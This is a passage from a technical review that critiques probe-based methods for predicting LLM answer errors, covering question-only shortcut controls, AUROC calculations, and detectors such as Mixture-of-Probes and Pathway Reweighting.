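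Seo and colleagues list several more shortcuts, including questions whose answers change over time ("How old is Barack Obama?"). They expect that others remain undiscovered, so they estimate the combined effect instead of trying to remove each one by hand.

### The Approximate Question-side Effect

The estimate takes five steps.

1. Llama answers every question, and the team labels each answer right or wrong.
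2. A small neural network learns to predict these labels from Llama's hidden state at the point where it is about to write its answer. This is the ordinary probe.
3. Sentence-BERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters that summarises the meaning of a text, converts each question into a vector.
4. A second network of the same design learns to predict Llama's labels from the Sentence-BERT vector. Its score is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE).
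5. The team subtracts the AQE from the probe's score and treats the difference as the model-side part:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{model}} \approx \mathcal{A}_{\text{probe}} - \mathcal{A}_{\text{question}}$$

Sentence-BERT can recognise a question's topic and format, but Seo and colleagues assume that it is too small to store many facts. The facts it does store should therefore be unrelated to those that Llama stores.

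That assumption could fail in either direction. Sentence-BERT was also trained on text, so its vectors may separate famous names from obscure ones, and Llama stores more facts about famous people. The subject's popularity would then count as question-side information. Llama's hidden state may also represent a question's topic or difficulty in more detail than Sentence-BERT can, and the subtraction would count that detail as model-side information. Predicting Llama's errors from the hidden states of another large model would be a stricter control.

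AUROC scores generally don't add, so the subtraction can also understate the model-side signal. Suppose the question-side and model-side signals are independent, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If each signal scores 76 alone, the two together score 84. The subtraction leaves 8 points for the model side, even though that signal alone is 26 points better than guessing. The difference therefore measures how much the hidden state adds to a question-only classifier, not how well the model's knowledge would predict errors by itself.

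### Results by dataset

The table gives AUROC scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. "New topics" means that the training and test questions come from different topics.

| Dataset | Questions | Question only (AQE) | Hidden-state probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Same topics | 82.61 | 88.76 | 6.15 |
| ParaRel | New topics | 57.55 | 70.34 | 12.79 |
| HotpotQA | All | 70.14 | 80.58 | 10.44 |
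| HotpotQA | No comparison questions | 55.37 | 73.17 | 17.80 |
| Mintaka | All | 66.67 | 77.09 | 10.42 |
| Mintaka | No yes/no or numerical questions | 64.06 | 75.70 | 11.64 |
| Mintaka | As above, new topics | 61.62 | 72.79 | 11.17 |
| Explain | Same topics | 69.40 | 84.68 | 15.28 |
| Explain | New topics | 61.89 | 68.55 | 6.66 |

On ParaRel, the question alone predicts errors almost as well as a probe on the hidden state. On new topics, the question-only score falls by 25 points and the probe's by 18. For Llama-3-70B, the question-only score also falls more, from 85.98 to 53.29, while the probe's falls from 89.88 to 68.66. A high score on a random split of ParaRel is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects knowledge stored in the model.

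Seo and colleagues also conclude that probes make more use of model-side information once the shortcuts are gone, because the difference usually grows. The growth may come from the AUROC scale instead. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, the AUROC that the model-side signal would have alone follows from

$$z_{\text{model}} = \sqrt{z_{\text{probe}}^2 - z_{\text{question}}^2}$$

where $z$ is the point on the standard normal curve that has the AUROC (as a fraction) to its left. For ParaRel with familiar topics, this gives $\sqrt{1.214^2 - 0.939^2} \approx 0.77$, or an AUROC of about 78. With new topics, the result is about 69. By this calculation, the model-side signal became weaker on new topics, even though the subtraction roughly doubled.

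The HotpotQA results need more caution. The paper gives two question-only scores for the full set, 70.14 and 68.37, and the lower one is identical to the score for another dataset, HaluEval. Seo and colleagues use the lower score to calculate their reported difference of 12.21. (For the full Mintaka set, they report a difference of 8.54, but their scores give 10.42.) Without comparison questions, the question-only classifier has an AUROC of 55.37, yet its accuracy is 76%, five percentage points better than always predicting "wrong". That accuracy would normally require an AUROC of at least 59, so one of these figures is probably incorrect.

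The 70B model's question-only score on HotpotQA also falls when comparison questions are removed, from 63.78 to 54.56, which supports the general finding. But how much the hidden state adds depends heavily on the measure. With comparison questions removed, the 8B model's hidden state adds 17.80 points of AUROC but only 0.28 points of accuracy.

Seo and colleagues built Explain, a dataset of requests for open-ended explanations of subjects such as Winston Churchill. On new topics, the hidden state's advantage over the question-only classifier falls from 15.28 to 6.66 points. They take this as a warning that probes which seem to work on long answers may generalise badly.

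### Asking for one word

The team also looked for a signal that depends less on the question's topic. They started from the probability that Llama gives to the first word of its answer, because one number can carry less information about the topic than a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. But in a normal answer, this probability is often high for reasons unrelated to knowledge. On Explain, for example, 84.5% of Llama's answers start by repeating part of the subject's name.

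They add "You must answer in only one word" to the prompt, which cuts that share to 12.1%. For the question about *Breaking Dawn*, Llama's most likely first token is now the start of "Twilight", the series the book belongs to, so the probability better reflects what the model can recall. The method averages the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, with the number of tokens (up to 30) chosen on the training data.

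On ParaRel with new topics, the one-word prompt raises the AUROC of this confidence score from 59.51 to 73.12, above the hidden-state probe's 70.34. Combining the two gives 76.09. On Mintaka with new topics, the confidence score reaches 75.51, compared with 72.79 for the probe.

On familiar ParaRel topics, however, the one-word prompt slightly lowers the confidence score, to 69.23, far below the probe's 88.76. Confidence also remains a weak signal when the answer can't fit into one word. On Explain with new topics, the one-word prompt raises the confidence score from 50.57 to 62.28, which only matches the question-only classifier. Confidence can also benefit from shortcuts, because a yes/no question leaves fewer plausible first words. When comparison questions are removed from HotpotQA, the confidence score falls by about 4 points, though the probe's falls by 7.

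### Prediction before the answer

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, also predict errors before a model starts its answer. They train a logistic probe on each attention head's output at the last prompt token and keep the best head in each layer. They then average the log-odds from all layers with equal weights.

On TruthfulQA, each of six models wrote its own answers, and GPT-5.4 judged them. HalluTracer's AUROC ranged from 71.24 for Llama-3.1-8B to 80.97 for Qwen2.5-32B. The method scored higher on three other benchmarks, up to 98.54, but there the prompt contains the statement that the probe classifies, so those results don't show how well a model's errors can be predicted from a question.

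On TruthfulQA, the probe might detect that the model lacks a fact, or only that the question belongs to a category the model often gets wrong. Guo and colleagues used a five-fold split without holding out whole topics, so the probe could learn either. They found that statement length predicts little on the three statement benchmarks (55.5 at most), but that doesn't rule out the possibility that topic is predictive. The question-only classifier from Seo and colleagues would be a more demanding comparison.

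Averaging over layers may be useful for studying question-to-answer flow. On the statement benchmarks, it beat the single layer that did best in training in all 18 comparisons, by 0.55 to 5.15 points. Learning a weight for each layer barely changed the result with full training data, and without extra regularisation it did worse with a sixteenth of the data. Luo and colleagues' labels can vary with the layer the probe reads, but a score averaged over layers would give each answer one label per token position.

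### Text that includes the answer

Liu and colleagues tested how much a classifier can predict from text alone when it is given the model's answer as well as the question. They trained several text classifiers on the same multi-hop questions as their detector, which combines the model's internal signals. The simplest classifiers use weighted word counts, and the largest is e5-base, a text encoder with 110 million parameters that they fine-tuned for the task. When Qwen3.5-9B answered from a passage, the classifiers' input included the passage too.

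| AUROC | Multi-hop test | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book: word counts, logistic regression | 78.5 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| Closed-book: fine-tuned e5-base | 83.1 | 84.9 | 77.1 | 76.5 |
| Closed-book: fused detector | 83.9 | 92.4 | 81.4 | 87.4 |
| With passage: word counts, logistic regression | 90.1 | 86.3 | 81.9 | 80.7 |
| With passage: fine-tuned e5-base | 90.0 | 81.4 | 62.0 | 63.7 |
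| With passage: fused detector | 93.2 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 93.0 |

In the closed-book setting, e5-base comes within a point of the fused detector on the multi-hop test but falls 4 to 11 points behind on the three new datasets. With a passage, it does worse than the simple word counts on the new datasets, which suggests overfitting. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the text classifiers' success to links between an answer's form and its correctness that hold in one dataset but not in another.

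Mixing datasets creates another shortcut. The multi-hop test combines about 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and Qwen's closed-book accuracy on them is 37.8%, 36.4% and 14.0%. A classifier that identified only each question's dataset, and rated MuSiQue answers as the most likely to be wrong, would have an AUROC of about 63. The fused detector can also benefit from this shortcut. It scores 83.9 on the mixture, but 84.4, 79.2 and 80.4 on the three datasets separately.

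The internal signals outperform these text classifiers on new datasets, which is good evidence that the signals contain information the classifiers miss. It is weaker evidence that Qwen represents its own lack of knowledge, because a much larger text classifier might have learned that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina and could then judge the answer without access to Qwen's hidden states.

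### What the knockout removes

Luo and colleagues' knockout blocks the subject and the property together. This cuts off the route a recalled fact could take to the answer, but it also hides much of the topic and the type of question. If the verdict changes, we can't tell which loss caused it.

Suppose a probe has learned that the model usually answers questions about capitals correctly, and that this adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "right". Without that information, the log-odds for the answer "Columbia" are −0.8. Blocking attention from the question removes the information, so the probe's probability that "Columbia" is right falls from 0.67 to 0.31. The prediction changes from right to wrong, and the answer counts as question-anchored even though the probe never used anything the model had stored about South Carolina.

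Losing information about an easy topic would push the probe's prediction towards "wrong", which could also explain why question-anchored answers are more accurate. PopQA's fixed templates make the type of fact especially easy to learn.

The word "Columbia" reveals part of the topic, which limits the effect at answer tokens. A probe there can still predict that the question was probably about a place, but the word alone isn't enough to distinguish a question about a capital from one about a birthplace.

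Seo and colleagues' figures are for predictions made before the answer, so they don't transfer directly to probes that read the answer tokens. They chose this setting because a probe that also has access to the answer could measure how well the answer fits the question without detecting what the model knows. Orgad and colleagues' probe at the exact answer could separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which no question-only classifier can do. Topic and question type therefore can't explain everything that answer-token probes detect, though they may still contribute to many of the probes' predictions.

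Token patching with subjects of the same kind, such as replacing South Carolina with Georgia, would help separate the two explanations. The topic and the type of question stay the same, so the probe's prediction of whether "Columbia" is correct should change if the probe uses the link between Columbia and South Carolina, but not if it relies only on topic and question type.

Another test would follow the ParaRel split and train the correctness probe on some PopQA templates, then run the knockout on others, so the probe could not have learned how accurate the model is on the test templates. If the knockout still changed many of the probe's predictions, the loss of a familiar topic would be a much less likely explanation.

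## Detectors that use the dependence on the question

A detector may judge an answer better if it can estimate which of the two groups the answer belongs to, even if the groups don't correspond to two mechanisms. Luo and colleagues built two detectors on this idea, Mixture-of-Probes and Pathway Reweighting. Both scored higher than a single plain probe for all six base models on all four benchmarks. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the grouping, especially for Pathway Reweighting.

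### Mixture-of-Probes

Mixture-of-Probes combines three linear classifiers. All three read the model's ordinary hidden state at the last exact answer token, in the layer where the plain probe works best. The team trained one classifier to detect errors among question-anchored answers and another to detect errors among answer-anchored ones. The third is the group probe, which estimates the probability $\pi$ that an answer is question-anchored. The detector's output is a weighted average:

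$$p(\text{wrong}) = \pi\, p_Q(\text{wrong}) + (1-\pi)\, p_A(\text{wrong})$$

Here $p_Q$ and $p_A$ are the outputs of the two specialised probes. Suppose $p_Q$ is 0.2 and $p_A$ is 0.7 for the answer "Columbia". If the group probe gives $\pi = 0.8$, the result is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.30$, and the detector accepts the answer. If $\pi$ is 0.3, the result is 0.55, and the detector flags it.

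The knockout is needed only for labelling the training answers. A new answer takes one ordinary pass through the model and three weighted sums.

The labelling step may have a weakness. In Llama-3-8B, the plain probe has 4,096 weights and only 2,000 training answers, so it can fit those answers almost perfectly. Its first predictions on them would then be nearly all correct, whereas many of its predictions on new answers are wrong. If the team labelled the training answers with a probe already trained on them, the groups in training would differ from the groups at test time. The paper does not specify whether the team trained the probe on different answers from the ones they labelled.

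### Pathway Reweighting

Pathway Reweighting changes the hidden state that the probe reads. It rescales the attention that the exact answer tokens pay to the exact question tokens, in every layer up to the probe's layer:

$$\tilde{A}^{\ell}(i,j) = (1+s)\,A^{\ell}(i,j), \qquad s = \pi\,\alpha_Q^{\ell} - (1-\pi)\,\alpha_A^{\ell}$$

Position $i$ is an exact answer token and position $j$ is an exact question token. All other links keep their weights. Each attention head has its own pair of positive factors, $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_A$, which are trained together with the probe's weights while the language model stays frozen.

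Suppose both factors are 0.5 and a head at "Columbia" puts a weight of 0.10 on "Carolina". If $\pi$ is 0.9, then $s$ is 0.40 and the weight rises to 0.14, so the hidden state at "Columbia" contains more of what the head takes from "Carolina". If $\pi$ is 0.2, then $s$ is −0.30 and the weight falls to 0.07, so the rest of the state counts for relatively more. At $s = -1$ the weight would be 0. If $\alpha_A$ is greater than 1, the new weight can be negative, in which case the head subtracts the information instead of adding it.

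The estimate $\pi$ comes from the probe's layer, but the method uses it to change attention in that layer and the layers below. A detector therefore needs a second pass through the model after the one that supplies $\pi$. Luo and colleagues rescale attention only during detection, so the rescaling does not affect the model's answers.

This intervention is narrower than the knockout used to assign the group labels, because it adjusts only the direct links to the exact answer tokens. Information can still travel from "Carolina" to "is" and then to "Columbia" at its normal strength. Pathway Reweighting also avoids the knockout's problem with unfamiliar activations, because it trains its probe on the rescaled activations.

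### Scores on the four benchmarks

The table gives each detector's AUROC for Llama-3-8B, on the 100-point scale. It includes two controls for Mixture-of-Probes. The random gate assigns answers to the specialised probes at random, and the plain ensemble replaces those probes with two ordinary ones.

| Detector (Llama-3-8B) | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 88.71 | 77.58 | 82.23 | 70.20 |
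| Random gate | 75.52 | 69.17 | 79.88 | 66.56 |
| Plain ensemble | 89.11 | 78.73 | 84.57 | 71.21 |
| Mixture-of-Probes | 92.11 | 81.18 | 85.45 | 74.64 |
| Pathway Reweighting | 94.01 | 83.13 | 87.81 | 79.10 |

The pattern is similar in the other models. The numbers below are the differences from the plain probe's score, in points, averaged over all six models.

| Change from the plain probe | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
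|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gate | −11.8 | −8.8 | −8.7 | −7.2 |
| Plain ensemble | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Mixture-of-Probes | +2.6 | +3.1 | +2.0 | +3.3 |
| Pathway Reweighting | +4.3 | +4.7 | +4.4 | +7.4 |

Pathway Reweighting gains most on Natural Questions in five of the six models, all except Mistral-7B-v0.3. Its largest gain is 11.6 points, from 74.83 to 86.45, for Llama-3.2-1B. Its gains are smallest for Llama-3-70B, at 2.6 to 3.9 points.

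Natural Questions is also where the plain probe does worst, so it has the most room for improvement. The ranking of datasets can change if improvement is measured as a share of the gap between the plain probe's score and a perfect score. In Llama-3-8B, Pathway Reweighting closes 47% of that gap on PopQA and 30% on Natural Questions.

The scores are averages over three random seeds, and the team gives no confidence intervals. Some of the smaller gains, such as 0.87 points for Mixture-of-Probes on HotpotQA in Mistral-7B-v0.1, could be noise. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because both detectors beat the plain probe in all 24 comparisons.

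### What the controls for Mixture-of-Probes rule out

The random gate shows that the two specialised probes give different outputs and that it matters which one scores an answer. That could happen without two mechanisms. In the earlier hypothetical example, 68% of question-anchored answers and 32% of answer-anchored ones are correct, with 50 answers in each group. Suppose each specialised probe has learned only its own group's error rate, so that $p_Q$ is always 0.32, $p_A$ is always 0.68, and neither probe can tell answers within its group apart. The mixture then has an AUROC of 68 with a perfect group estimate and 50 with a random gate.

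The plain ensemble is the more useful control. Mixture-of-Probes beats it in all 24 comparisons, by 0.6 to 4.5 points, so averaging the outputs of two probes does not explain the gain. But it is unclear how the ensemble's two ordinary probes differed. Logistic regression with the standard penalty has a single best solution, so two probes with the same training data and settings would be identical.

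Another possible explanation is that the mixture is more flexible. Each specialised probe is linear, but its weight depends on the hidden state, so the mixture is nonlinear. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROC never differed by more than 1 point out of 100. Mixture-of-Probes gained more than that in 23 of its 24 comparisons. This makes flexibility alone a less likely explanation, although the linear probes compared with neural networks already scored above 90 on the hardest dataset in that study, which left less room for improvement.

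The quality of the plain probe matters too. Luo and colleagues trained their plain probe with the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library, which apply only a mild penalty to large weights. Lee and colleagues used a penalty a thousand times as strong and found that none of twelve more elaborate probe designs beat the resulting logistic regression. The stronger penalty added 2.4 points in their data, close to the average gain of 2.7 points for Mixture-of-Probes. The effect may differ for answers that a model writes itself, but a plain probe with a tuned penalty would still be a fairer baseline.

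Neither control tests whether this particular split causes the improvement. The team could instead divide the training answers by the plain probe's initial prediction, or by the popularity of the subject, and then train two specialised probes and a gate in the same way. If those mixtures did as well, we could infer little from the improvement about dependence on the question. If they did worse, that would be decent evidence that the knockout labels contain extra information.

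### The missing control for Pathway Reweighting

Pathway Reweighting scores higher, but its controls are weaker. It adds both the group estimate and trainable parameters inside the model. If the probe reads layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 heads per layer, the method adds $16 \times 32 \times 2 = 1{,}024$ new factors. Luo and colleagues report no version that rescales the same links without the group estimate, which would help separate the effects of the two changes.

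Such a version would be easy to build by setting $\pi$ to 0.5 for every answer, which makes $s$ the same for all answers while each head keeps its own learned adjustment. If this version did nearly as well, the benefit would come from adapting the attention in general. Shuffling the values of $\pi$ between answers would be another useful test.

Results from another method show that general adaptation alone can produce gains of this size. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) inserts a few trainable vectors among the token embeddings of a frozen model and trains them together with a linear probe. The method has no group estimate and treats every answer alike. On TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC over a plain probe as follows.

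| Model | Plain probe | With trainable vectors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 76.6 | 79.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2 | 85.6 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.5 | 86.8 | 11.3 |

On the same benchmark, Pathway Reweighting gained 2.6 to 7.1 points. The comparison is loose because Mrykhin and Malykh used different models and 10,000 training questions instead of 2,000. Their method is also more flexible, because its five inserted vectors contain 20,480 trainable numbers in Qwen3-8B and can influence every later position instead of a few chosen links.

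The results also suggest that a plain probe is a weak baseline. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, an adapted probe that read the model's state before the model wrote the answer did better than a plain probe that read the finished answer.

The method of training may account for part of the gain as well. Luo and colleagues fitted the plain probe with scikit-learn, but trained the probe in Pathway Reweighting with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the parameters in small steps. They used batches of 512 answers and went through the 2,000 training answers ten times, which makes about 40 steps. Stopping so early keeps the weights small and can reduce overfitting, much as a stronger penalty does. A plain probe trained with the same 40 steps would show how much this contributes. (Mrykhin and Malykh's comparison has a similar flaw, since they too fitted the plain probe with scikit-learn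 and trained the other one by gradient steps.)

With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam usually moves a parameter by at most about 0.01 per step, so each $\alpha$ can move by roughly 0.4 over 40 steps. Because the paper gives neither the starting nor the final values of $\alpha$, we can't tell whether the trained detector changes the flow from the question by 5% or by 50%.

The formula also fixes the signs of the adjustments. Both factors are positive, so a high $\pi$ can only strengthen the links and a low $\pi$ can only weaken them. Training can shrink an adjustment towards zero but cannot reverse it. The team never tried the opposite adjustment, so the good scores don't establish that question-anchored answers are easier to judge with more information from the question. A version that allowed negative factors could learn the direction from the data.

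### Using the detectors outside the experiments

Both detectors need the exact answer token, which GPT-4o locates in these experiments, so neither can score an answer in which GPT-4o finds none. The plain probe has the same requirement, so this doesn't bias the comparison, but relying on GPT-4o undercuts the aim of detecting errors without external help. A user who sends each question and answer to GPT-4o could also ask it whether the answer is right, and the experiments don't include that baseline. Pathway Reweighting also needs the exact question tokens for every new answer, while Mixture-of-Probes needs them only for labelling its training data.

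Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors also need the model's internal states, which companies that offer a model only through an interface do not usually provide. One way around this is to run the question and answer through a different, open model and probe that one. Mrykhin and Malykh tried this with their own method on TriviaQA, using three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B. Qwen3-32B was typically the best detector, even for answers that another model had written. If someone did the same with Mixture-of-Probes, the group estimate would describe how the open model processes the answer, and might have little to do with the knowledge encoded in the original model.

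No independent team appears to have published a reproduction of either detector. The paper also reports no test of a detector on a benchmark other than the one it was trained on, although poor transfer is a well-known weakness of correctness probes. Adapting the model's internal processing does not obviously improve transfer. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained such a method on two datasets and tested it on a third, it scored only 51.6 to 62.5 with Gemma 3 12B, compared with 51.2 to 56.8 for a plain probe. Their datasets cover trivia, mathematics and medicine, so transfer between PopQA and TriviaQA could well be better.

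Mixture-of-Probes has an additional risk on new data, because the group probe has to transfer along with the two specialised ones. With a random gate, which carries no information about the group, the mixture scored 2 to 19 points below the plain probe in every model and on every benchmark. A mixture that helps on familiar questions could therefore do worse than a single probe on unfamiliar ones. The team already has separate detectors for all four benchmarks, so it could test this without new training by applying each one to the other three.
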